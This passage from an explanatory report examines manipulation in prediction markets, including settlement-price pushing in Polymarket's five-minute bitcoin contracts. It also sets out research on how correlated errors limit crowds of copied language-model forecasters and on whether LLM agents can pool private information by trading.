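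Although the market was famous, it may not have been able to absorb such bets easily. The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* describes another bettor who placed a large order the same week and got a far worse price than expected. Analysts at the data firm Kaiko thought the market lacked liquidity, meaning it had too few standing offers to fill large orders without moving the price much.

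### Pushing the price that settles the bet

Traders on Polymarket have since found a way to profit without misleading anyone about a probability. In February 2026 the exchange launched contracts that pay 1 if bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, find that some traders apparently bought these contracts and then traded bitcoin itself in the last seconds to move the settlement price, the bitcoin price that decides who gets paid. This is closer to changing an outcome than to distorting a forecast.

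A small push can be enough, because bitcoin moves by less than 0.07 percent in half of all five-minute windows. After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50 percent in the final ten seconds of the typical window, relative to the rest of it. The burst was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was still priced between 0.40 and 0.60 ten seconds before the end, when a push was most likely to matter. A move caused by real news should last, but about a quarter of the final price move in those windows reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

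Dai and colleagues estimate that, in the 10% of windows with the largest final bursts, 821 accounts made $8.2 million over two months and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. These figures are less certain than the trading pattern because the researchers identified the accounts partly by their profits in those same windows, so some accounts may just have been lucky. The profits also exclude whatever the accounts lost by trading bitcoin.

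Market makers who had sold the contracts might also buy or sell bitcoin to protect themselves. Dai and colleagues reply that such hedging makes little sense when a contract is priced above 0.90, because a small change in bitcoin's price then barely affects the contract's value. Yet favorites in that range lost 34 percent of the time when a large burst of trading went against them, compared with 1 percent in normal windows. Part of that difference would appear even without manipulators, because late news can also cause heavy trading and make a favorite lose.

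A rule change provides better evidence. In August 2026, after press reports about the study's first version, Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, which soon covered the final 60 seconds. With a 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The bursts and reversals largely disappeared after the change. Even under the old rule, Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts had shown only a 7 percent increase and no reversal, since bitcoin has more time to move well away from its starting price.

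US law already requires that listed contracts be "not readily susceptible to manipulation," and staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, reaffirmed this for event contracts in 2026. When a contract depends on another market, an averaged settlement price helps to meet that standard. It doesn't prevent a false forecast in an election market, because the election result, not a price, settles the contract.

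### Thin and thick markets

The field evidence only partly supports the common expectation that thick markets are hard to manipulate. People usually call a market thick if a lot of money changes hands in it.

| Market | Size of the distortion | Money behind it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TradeSports, October 2004 | 44 points | About $20,000 | About 5 minutes |
| Iowa, 2000 | About 2.5 points in the contract on the winner | $3,116 over eleven sets of trades | Half gone in 2 hours, all in 12 |
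| Intrade, 2012 | Part of a gap of 5 to 10 points to Betfair | $6.9 million | Several days, most strongly in the last hours |
| Manifold, 2023–24 | 5 points | At most $2 a market | More than half left after 60 days |

Iowa's markets were tiny compared with Intrade, with only $167,000 traded during the whole 2000 campaign, yet their prices recovered from planted trades within hours. They had about a thousand active traders, all following one heavily reported election, and nobody could invest more than $500. On Manifold, the average market had attracted 27 traders by the time of the manipulation, and most markets had seen no trading that day. Intrade had far more money and traders, but Trader B's budget was large even for Intrade, and rivals couldn't add money on election night.

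Total volume alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a false price will last. A false price disappears quickly when other people are watching, have their own reasons to think it wrong, and can promptly put up enough money to match the manipulator's. Betfair's price gave Intrade's traders a good reason to think Romney contracts were overpriced, but on election day they couldn't act on it fast enough. It still helped people who only read the prices, because they could see that the two exchanges differed.

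The size of the push may also matter. A fall of 44 points in three minutes, with no news to explain it, gives traders a reason to buy, while a change of 5 points could easily reflect somebody's honest opinion. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large pushes fade because nobody believes them, so a patient manipulator might do best with moderate ones. Their experiments can't confirm this, because every push within each experiment was the same size.

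They also expect that a 4-point push would last longer in markets with much more money than Manifold. It would cost more to make, but also more to undo, and other traders might assume that anyone who spends so much must know something. To test this, researchers would have to risk large sums of their own in the few markets of that size.

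## How many independent forecasters is a crowd of copies worth?

The Iowa markets had about a thousand active traders, and planted price moves there faded within hours. A thousand AI agents may not offer the same protection if they all run on one model, because they may all misjudge the same question in the same way, and then none of them sees a reason to correct the price. How much a crowd of copies adds to a single copy depends on the error correlation ρ, which is 0 when two forecasters' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

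### Averaging errors that overlap

Suppose N forecasters each state a probability and someone averages them. Each forecaster's error is zero on average and has variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the average combines N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

[N · σ² + N(N − 1) · ρσ²] / N² = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding forecasters shrinks the term (1 − ρ)/N but does not change ρ. When the forecasters are copies of one model, the shared part of their error comes from the model and has variance ρσ². The random part comes from sampling and has variance (1 − ρ)σ², and only this part averages out.

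The average of N independent forecasters would have variance σ²/N. The effective number of forecasters, N_eff, is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as reliable as that of the correlated group. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the variance above gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| ρ | N_eff for 10 forecasters | N_eff for 1,000 forecasters | Ceiling |
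|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation between forecasters' errors, ρ, is 0.7, averaging ten forecasters makes the typical error about 15 percent smaller than one forecaster's. Averaging 1,000 reduces it by only 16 percent. If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging ten would reduce it by 68 percent.

Survey statisticians know this result from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, where it corrects for samples whose members resemble each other. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out what it means for someone who consults dependent experts, including the limit on how many independent experts they can be worth. In voting, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority of a large group is almost certainly right if the voters err independently and each is right more often than not. Ladha (1992) showed that a majority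 can still beat a single voter when votes are correlated, as long as the correlation isn't too high.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured the two parts of the error directly, using 2.5 million answers from 15 small models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. For a typical model, the shared part made up 91 percent of the variance, so by the formula thirty copies are worth 1.1 independent forecasters. The error of a team of thirty was a median of 1.7 percent lower than a single agent's.

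### Shared mistakes and shared information

The effective number measures how much a crowd's average improves on one of its own members, not how accurate that average is. Suppose ten people have a typical error of 0.20 each and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, while ten copies of a model have a typical error of 0.10 each and a correlation of 0.7. The people are worth 3.6 independent forecasters and the copies only 1.4, but the copies' average is still more accurate, with a typical error of 0.085 compared with 0.106 for the people's.

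A crowd of copies can be accurate if the model they share is accurate, but it can't be much more accurate than that model. The ten best bots on Metaculus have roughly tied with ten professional forecasters, so the shared model could realistically be accurate.

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when nobody has made a mistake. Two forecasters who both say 0.50 before a fair coin toss will both be off by 0.50 in the same direction, and nobody could have done better. Two forecasters who read the same good poll will give similar forecasts, and both will look wrong if the unlikely candidate wins. But if the public evidence supports 0.50 and every copy says 0.30, the copies share a mistake. A better informed trader could profit from it, but adding more copies would not reveal it. Most measurements of ρ mix bad luck, shared information and shared mistakes.

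### Ten copies of Llama in a market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between copies that trade with each other. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model Meta released in 2024, traded in an LMSR market with b set to 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and each had one true and one false answer.

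Each agent started with $100. In each of three rounds, the agents traded one at a time in random order. An agent saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. If its confidence was higher than that answer's price, the agent spent a fraction of its money equal to the difference. Winnings carried over through all 50 questions in a trial, so agents with a good record could bet more.

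Begin and colleagues listed the questions each agent got wrong and correlated these lists between agents. The average correlation was 0.70, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. This average covers only pairs of honest agents, though some of the markets also contained dishonest ones. The agents tended to be either all correct or all wrong on a question, which would happen far less often with independent guessers.

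Begin and colleagues also varied the number of agents:

| Agents | Accuracy | ρ | N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with no market | 70.2 ± 1.7% | – | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6 ± 4.0% | 0.64 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0 ± 2.8% | 0.66 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0 ± 5.8% | 0.68 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6 ± 1.5% | 0.67 | 1.48 |

The last column is calculated by putting each measured ρ into the formula, so it stays flat only because ρ barely changed. The accuracy column is separate evidence, and it shows no sign that more agents help.

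Nor should anyone expect much of a gain. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a standard formula for the error rate of a majority vote among an unlimited number of voters:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √r)

Here α is one voter's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is the correlation between the voters' underlying leanings. When each voter is wrong 30 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.70 between their right and wrong answers corresponds to an r of about 0.90. The majority is then wrong 29 percent of the time. A market isn't a vote, but if it also improves on a single forecaster by about one percentage point, five trials of 50 questions are far too few to detect the improvement.

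For the same reason, the data don't show that a market does worse than a single agent. Begin and colleagues write that the ten-agent market, at 67.6 percent, "fails to match" the single agent at 70.2 percent. But the margin of error on 67.6 is 5.2 points, twice the gap. They also list this same result for a market with one dishonest agent, and their other runs with ten honest agents gave 68.0 and 70.4 percent.

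The agents could see the price and follow each other, but that probably explains little of the correlation. When Begin and colleagues ran the same model repeatedly outside a market, the runs still had a correlation of 0.59 in one test and 0.65 in another.

### Before and after preference optimization

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection (pre-training), then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Many models next go through preference optimization, which trains them on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Begin and colleagues suspected that this last stage concentrates the model's probability on one favored answer, so that separate runs give that answer more often.

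To test this, they compared published versions of the same model from before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method. They used the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 models in two sizes and a Princeton group's pair based on Llama 3.

| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
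| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The correlation rose in all three models. Begin and colleagues rely mainly on the Tulu models, because the Princeton model started with accuracy close to 50 percent, the level of random guessing, and random guesses are uncorrelated. Much of the correlation in the Tulu models was there before DPO. Llama 3.1 already had a ρ of 0.36 after pre-training alone, so preference optimization seems to strengthen an agreement that earlier training creates.

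A higher ρ also doesn't necessarily mean more shared failures. If a model has error rate α, the chance that two copies both get a question wrong is

α² + ρ · α(1 − α)

After DPO, the chance of forecasters being wrong together rose from 25 to 29 percent for the small Tulu model. For the large one it fell from 20 to 18 percent, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the rise in correlation. Begin and colleagues conclude that markets become more uniform as models become more aligned, but the large model's more uniform crowd would have been wrong together less often.

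Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a slight change in the other direction. They trained three small models, each with two different prompts, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The average correlation between the six model-prompt combinations fell from 0.17 to 0.15. This doesn't contradict Begin and colleagues' result, since most of the pairs were of different models rather than copies of one model. The training was also very short, and the direction of the change depended on which models they included.

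### Models from different companies

If copies agree too much, a market could draw on several models. Begin and colleagues tested four small models from different developers and found an average correlation of 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between runs of the same model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers far more models but instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Among 349 models on another, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities.

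Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Counting a market's independent forecasters by brand name would have counted these models as two.

Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't work for yes-or-no contracts, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. It also doesn't show how often two models are wrong on the same questions, which is needed to calculate ρ.

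In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the titles and descriptions of 568 resolved Metaculus questions and asked for a probability on each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the correlation was still 0.78 without the 154 most suspicious questions. Spiro puts the effective size of the three-model group at about 1.3. The formula above gives 1.18.

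### Why 0.40 and 0.77 aren't comparable

The figures for how alike models from different companies are, 0.77 on forecasting questions and 0.40 on TruthfulQA, aren't directly comparable because the two studies define an error differently. Begin and colleagues record only whether an answer is right or wrong. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast. Two forecasters on the same question always share that outcome, which can make their errors look alike even when their forecasts differ.

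If one forecaster says 0.30 to every question and another always says 0.60, their errors have a correlation of 1, even though neither forecaster knows anything about any question. The errors are −0.70 and −0.40 when an event happens and 0.30 and 0.60 when it doesn't, so both rise and fall by the same amount.

This problem also affects well-informed forecasters. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob each had a tip that was right 80 percent of the time about an event with a starting chance of 0.50. Each forecasts 0.80 or 0.20, depending on the tip. Whether Alice is right is independent of whether Bob is right, so Begin and colleagues' measure gives a correlation of 0, while Spiro's gives 0.64. The different definitions could therefore explain the entire gap between 0.40 and 0.77.

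Spiro compares his 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which he cites from earlier research. The comparison is only meaningful if that research used the same measure on similar questions. The problem also affects the results of Fortuna and Bertalanič, who subtract the true value from each estimate. They report a correlation of 0.83 between different models' average errors, which falls to 0.64–0.67 with methods that give extreme quantities less influence.

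Spiro's figure is correct as a measure of how much averaging would help. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. His three models scored 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, and his correlations imply that their average would have scored about 0.150, better than the best of the three, even though the group counts as only 1.18 forecasters.

There is a simpler way to calculate this gain. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. If forecasters state p₁, p₂ and so on, their average is p̄ and the outcome is y, then

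(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term is the spread of the forecasts around their average. Whatever the outcome, it is exactly how much lower the average's squared error is than the mean of the forecasters' own squared errors. If two forecasters say 0.60 and 0.80, the spread is 0.01, so averaging lowers the squared error by 0.01.

But a researcher can't detect a shared mistake from the spread of forecasts, since a group that agrees may be right. Detecting one takes a better estimate of each event's probability, such as the forecast of a large and skilled crowd. Subtracting this estimate, instead of the outcome, from each model's forecast removes most of the bad luck that all forecasters share. The correlation between the remaining gaps would be the better measure for a market of copies, because another trader could correct those gaps. It would still count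 the crowd's errors as shared mistakes, so the crowd has to be clearly better than the models.

Spiro's data would allow such a test. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 on the same questions, about half the score of the best model, so the models' errors were not all due to bad luck.

### Measurements on newer models

All of this evidence comes from small or older models. Begin and colleagues' largest model had 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. TruthfulQA may also overstate the correlation, because its questions tend to elicit mistakes that are common in the text all models learn from.

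Newer models don't appear to be more independent. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better and compared their choices with reference labels. On the main test, each model was right about 92 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68), so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. Like Begin and colleagues' 0.40, this correlation is based on whether each answer was right or wrong, but the models were judging text, not forecasting.

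In mid-2026, Chen compared copies of a model with different models on the same exam questions. Repeated answers from the strongest model had a correlation of 0.80, while answers from six models of similar accuracy had a correlation of 0.42. Sharing a developer made little difference. In a pool of 15 models, the correlation on the harder test was 0.40 between models from the same company and 0.38 between models from different companies. On an easier mix of questions, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.46.

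Chen also shows that an average correlation can hide how often everyone fails at once. If three forecasters are each wrong half the time and no two are correlated, all three could be wrong together as often as a quarter of the time, or never. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while the correlations between pairs implied only about 2.1 percent. The 5.2 percent figure rests on just those 17 problems, and on a multiple-choice science test there was no question that all the models got wrong. Still, a false price is least likely to be corrected when every trader makes the same mistake, and a market's operator can't tell from the average ρ how often that will happen.

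A search found no direct measurement of ρ among copies of a late-2026 model on real forecasting questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) comes close. It reports that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1, each with its own web search, improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. If all pairs of runs were equally correlated, the correlation was about 0.93 on Spiro's measure, and averaging an unlimited number of runs would have improved the score only to 0.141. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports a similarly small gain for another model, from 0.166 for one forecast to 0.161 for the median of five.

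### Ways to make agents less alike

The easiest way to lower ρ is to raise the sampling temperature. In Begin and colleagues' tests, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered ρ from 0.85 to 0.54 while accuracy stayed near 70 percent. At 1.5, ρ fell to 0.21 and the effective number of independent agents among ten rose to 3.4, but each agent's accuracy fell to 62 percent.

The last result shows that the effective number can be misleading, because random noise makes copies disagree without giving them any new information. Fortuna and Bertalanič warn that a degraded agent has a lower ρ even if the shared part of its error does not shrink. They credit a method only if it reduces that shared part and improves the team. Changing the temperature altered their teams' error by about 1 percent at most.

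Assigning roles worked somewhat better. When Begin and colleagues told ten copies to act as a skeptic, a Bayesian, a domain expert and so on, ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.44 and the effective number rose from 1.6 to 2.05. Accuracy was 73.2 percent with roles and 70.4 percent without, a difference well within the margin of error. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found a small improvement from giving each agent its own prompt, but it was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods they had tried.

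Letting copies discuss a question makes their answers more alike. After three rounds of debate, disagreement within Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams had fallen by 93 percent while the shared error was almost unchanged, so the agents had converged on the model's own mistake.

Mixing models lowers the correlation, but by less than Begin and colleagues suggest. They estimate that a team of Llama and Qwen agents is worth about 2.3 effective forecasters. Ten agents would be worth 2.2 if every pair had the cross-model correlation of 0.40, but that would take ten different models. In a team of five Llama and five Qwen agents, 20 of the 45 pairs are copies of the same model. The team is worth about 1.9 forecasters if we use the measured correlations for those 20 pairs and assume that Llama and Qwen are as correlated as other pairs of models.

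Whether a mixed team forecasts better depends on how good its members are. On exam questions, Chen found that three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the strongest model by 2.7 points on average. But combining models of unequal quality usually lowered accuracy, because weaker models outvoted a strong one. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90 to 91.5 percent, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 percent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that the majority scored 84 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model.

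Aitchison and colleagues' study of 113 Metaculus questions from 2025 is the most direct comparison of copies with mixed teams in forecasting. They collected three forecasts per question from each of five models and tested 101 ways of combining five forecasts into a team. The best team used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was only the third best forecaster alone, but leaving it out reduced the team's performance most because its forecasts were the least like those of the other leading models.

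Aitchison and colleagues stress that the best team never relied on a single model, but their rules guaranteed this by letting no model fill more than three of the five places. A second test, in which they varied the weights of three models freely, gives better evidence. Combining Gemini and GPT-5 gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points. These gains are probably too high, because the researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions. They also give no margins of error.

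Two tests on 2026 events found even less benefit from averaging. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (*LLM-SoccerArena*, 2026) had seven leading models forecast all 104 World Cup matches. The average forecast beat the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. Tao, Li and Fan (*ForecastGym*, 2026) gave four models identical search results on questions from Polymarket and Kalshi. Their average forecast scored 0.219 and the best single model 0.217, while the market price scored 0.176.

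The same study suggests that giving agents different evidence may be a better way to make their forecasts differ than giving them different models. Tao and colleagues found that four search services returned few pages in common for each question. Switching a model from one service to another changed its Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. But the study did not measure whether agents using different services make different mistakes.

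## Can copies of one model combine private information by trading?

If copies of a model search different sources, each may find information the others lack, and a market could combine it. But the copies would have to trade with each other, and economic theory gives a reason to doubt that they would.

### Why rational traders may refuse to bet

Suppose every copy reads the same evidence and puts an event's probability at 0.60. No copy will sell for less than 0.60 or buy for more. At 0.60, neither side expects a profit, so the copies have no reason to trade.

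Different evidence alone doesn't solve this. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) prove that if rational, risk-averse traders have already made every trade that benefits both sides, private news gives them no reason to trade again. The traders can even start with different opinions, as long as they have already bet on those opinions and agree on how to interpret new evidence. The theorem also requires common knowledge that both sides want the trade, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

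The reason is that a willingness to bet reveals information. In an example adapted from Milgrom and Stokey, Bob pays Alice 1 if an event happens, and Alice pays Bob 1 if it doesn't. One of five clues is true:

| Clue | Chance that this clue is true | Chance of the event given the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

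Alice can't tell clue 1 from clue 2, or clue 3 from clue 4. Bob can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the true clue is 3. Alice knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she gives the event a two-thirds chance. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he gives it one third. Each expects to win a bet against the other, so naive traders would bet.

But Bob would refuse the bet if he saw clue 1, because the event would then be likely. If Alice knows that the clue is 1 or 2 and Bob accepts, it must be 2, which is bad for her, so she should refuse. She should also refuse if she sees clue 5. Bob can work this out. If he knows that the clue is 4 or 5 and Alice accepts, it must be 4, which is bad for him, so he should refuse too. That leaves clue 3, where the bet is exactly fair and even slightly cautious traders turn it down. The economist Milton Harris called this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after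 the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

An LMSR market maker avoids the problem because its operator subsidizes trading, even with better-informed traders. Copies with different information could each move the price in turn, but copies with identical information would still trade very little, because the first copy's trade would already reflect what the others know.

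Without a subsidy, copies might still trade because random sampling gives them different estimates. If one copy estimates a probability of 0.55 and another 0.65, they can agree to trade at 0.60, but only if each gives its own estimate more weight than the other's. Such trades add volume but no information. Copies can also trade with outsiders, including noise traders and manipulators.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes an order-book market with ten copies of GPT-5.2, each of which saw its own 200 random draws. In pilot runs, agents with a low tolerance for risk rarely traded, as the theorem would suggest, although they could also put their money into other investments. The researchers therefore left these agents out of the experiment.

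### Three agents and three countries

Galanis tested whether LLM agents can pool private signals when an LMSR market maker gives them a reason to trade. In each of 4,076 markets, three agents traded a contract that paid 1 if a company's profits exceeded 1 million. The payout depended on whether the company's sales had passed 1 million in each of three countries, A, B and C. Sales had an independent 50 percent chance of passing 1 million in each country.

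The agents knew these rules, and each also learned the result for one or two countries. Their combined information was always enough to determine the answer. Each agent had £1,000, and b was 100. One agent traded per round, in a fixed order, for three, six or nine rounds.

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so before every turn the program sent each agent the full trading history and that agent's earlier notes. The program also listed how far various purchases would move the price, so the agents didn't have to work out the LMSR formula.

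The market had four versions. The last column shows the price after each agent's first trade if all three reason correctly and move the price to their own belief.

| Version | Each agent knows | The contract pays if sales passed 1 million in | Sales actually passed 1 million in | Correct prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One country | At least two countries | All three | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | One country | All three countries | A and B only | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
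| Hard | One country | All three countries | All three | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | Two countries | Exactly two countries | All three | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

In the easy version, the first agent knows that A passed. The contract then pays unless both B and C failed, so the agent moves the price to 0.75. If A had failed, the agent would have moved it to 0.25, so the second agent can work out the first agent's signal from the price. The second agent also knows that B passed. Two countries are enough for the contract to pay, so the second agent moves the price to 1, and the third agent's signal doesn't change it.

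In the very hard version, the first agent knows about B and C, the second about A and C, and the third about A and B. The first sees that B and C both passed, so the contract pays only if A failed, and the agent sets the price at 0.50. The others can infer that B and C didn't both fail, because the contract would then be worthless and the price would be 0. The second agent sees that A and C both passed, learns nothing new from the first trade, and leaves the price at 0.50.

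The third agent sees that A and B both passed and has to work out whether C did too. If C had failed, the second agent would have seen that and known from the first trade that B and C didn't both fail, so it would have concluded that B passed. With A and B passing and C failing, it would have raised the price to 1. But the price stayed at 0.50, so C must have passed and the contract is worth 0.

To get this right, the third agent has to work out what the second would have concluded from the first agent's trade, and treat an unchanged price as evidence. The problem is a version of the well-known "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people can see each other's faces but not their own. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked them about it separately, but no agent seems to have recognized it while trading.

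All four contracts are separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem, fully rational traders would bring each contract's price to its true value if they could trade for long enough.

### How often the price reached the truth

The first wave of 1,772 markets, in January 2026, used eight models, from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. Eight teams each had three copies of one model, and four teams mixed models. The median price of the correct outcome was almost 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard version and 0.50 in the very hard version.

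In April, Galanis ran 576 markets with newer models. Three teams each used copies of a single model (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro), and a fourth had one of each. In the table, a final price is right if it was within 0.1 of the truth and confidently wrong if it was more than 0.9 away.

| Version | Right, January | Right, April | Near 0.50, January | Near 0.50, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
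|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% | 81% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Medium | 69% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% | 8% | 8% | 26% | 19% |
| Very hard | 19% | 17% | 38% | 66% | 30% | 10% |

In the very hard version, the newer models were confidently wrong much less often than the January models, but they didn't find the right answer more often. Two thirds of their markets ended near 0.50, so the final price didn't indicate the outcome. The January figures include some weak models, so a fairer comparison is with the four most capable January teams, which were right in 44 percent of hard markets and confidently wrong in 16 percent. The newer models show no clear improvement over those teams in hard markets.

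Galanis compares this with experiments in which most people reason at most two steps about what others know, though no human group traded in these markets. Even newer models have since replaced the April ones and may do better.

The good results in the easier versions are weaker evidence that agents pool information than they look. In the medium version, the third agent always trades last and knows that C failed, which is enough to show that the contract is worthless. The final price is right as long as this agent acts on its own signal. In the easy version, all the signals are favorable, so agents that overreact to good news also reach the right price.

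A transcript from one easy market shows this happening. The first agent correctly calculated a probability of 0.75. It needed to buy about 110 shares to move the price there from 0.50, but it bought 534 and pushed the price to 0.995. It paid about 465 for shares with a total expected value of 400.5 by its own estimate. The other two agents then bought 500 shares each at a price of about 1. The market ended at the right price, but the first trade had moved the price much further than the agent's information justified.

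The least capable teams' prices drifted toward 0.75 in both the hard and very hard versions, although the contract was worth 1 in one version and 0 in the other. Since each version always used the same sales results, the experiment can't fully separate good inference from a tendency to buy.

The agents also lost money, £46 each on average in the first wave. If the price had always ended at the truth, they would have earned £25 each from the market maker's subsidy. The operator therefore profited from traders it had expected to pay for their information. More capable agents earned more, but they earned less when their competitors were also capable. On average, the third agent to trade made a small profit, while the first two lost money.

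More trading rounds didn't make prices detectably more accurate. Prices were also no more accurate in a second wave of 1,728 markets, in which the agents first read a summary of the earlier results.

### A starting price in the wrong place

No agent in the experiment had an incentive from outside the market. The closest thing to manipulation was the opening price, which Galanis set at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70. In theory the starting price shouldn't matter, since the first agent moves the price to its own belief.

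On average, the opening price had no detectable effect on error, but the test was not very sensitive. Error was −ln(p), where p is the final price of the correct outcome, so a price of 0.50 scores 0.69 and a price of 0.30 scores 1.2. Galanis calculated that the experiment had less than an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 1.2.

The opening price did seem to matter in the very hard version. The contract was worth 0, but markets that opened at 0.30 unexpectedly did worse than those that opened further from 0. The difference was concentrated in the worst fifth of markets and didn't appear in the typical market. The effect on the average was weak in the first wave and no longer statistically significant when the second wave was included, but the effect on the worst markets remained.

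One possible explanation is that agents paid more attention to the direction of a trade than to the price it reached. A first agent who reasons correctly moves the price to 0.50, which means buying if the market opened at 0.30 and selling if it opened at 0.70. Buying looks like good news about the contract, and selling looks like bad news. The contract was worthless, so agents who followed the direction of the first trade would have been misled only when the market opened at 0.30. Galanis did not test this explanation.

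A displaced opening price is a much weaker challenge than a hostile trader. It appears only once, before anyone has traded, and agents had been told in their instructions that a market may open away from 0.50. The first agent can remove it with one trade, but a hostile trader can push the price again after every correction, wait for the final round, or make an order look like one from an informed trader.

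Suppose a hostile trader joins the hard version after the first agent has correctly set the price at 0.25, and sells until the price is almost 0. If the second agent takes this as a sign that A failed, the contract looks worthless whatever happened in B, so the agent leaves the price alone. The third agent reasons the same way and leaves the price alone whatever happened in C. When the first agent trades again, it knows that A passed, but it may take the fact that the others didn't buy as evidence that B or C failed. One false order can mislead all three agents in this way. A false opening price can't do so if the agents know that no trader set it.

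The instructions also warned agents that some traders might try to manipulate prices. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, people who suspected manipulation made poor use of accurate prices. The warning could have had a similar effect on the agents, but Galanis did not compare markets with and without it.

### Mixed teams and public messages

The evidence in the previous section suggests that different models make somewhat different mistakes, so mixing them might help. Galanis tested this indirectly, using the spread of a team's scores on a general index of model capability. In the first wave, a wider spread reduced the error in the worst markets but had no detectable effect on the average or median error.

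This is weak evidence about the value of independent mistakes, because three equally capable models from rival companies would have almost no spread even if they reasoned very differently. The first wave also had only four mixed teams, and each always traded in the same order. When a problem needs a step of reasoning that a model can't do, all its copies will probably fail, much as Begin and colleagues' agents tended to fail together on hard questions. Adding a different model helps only if that model can do the step.

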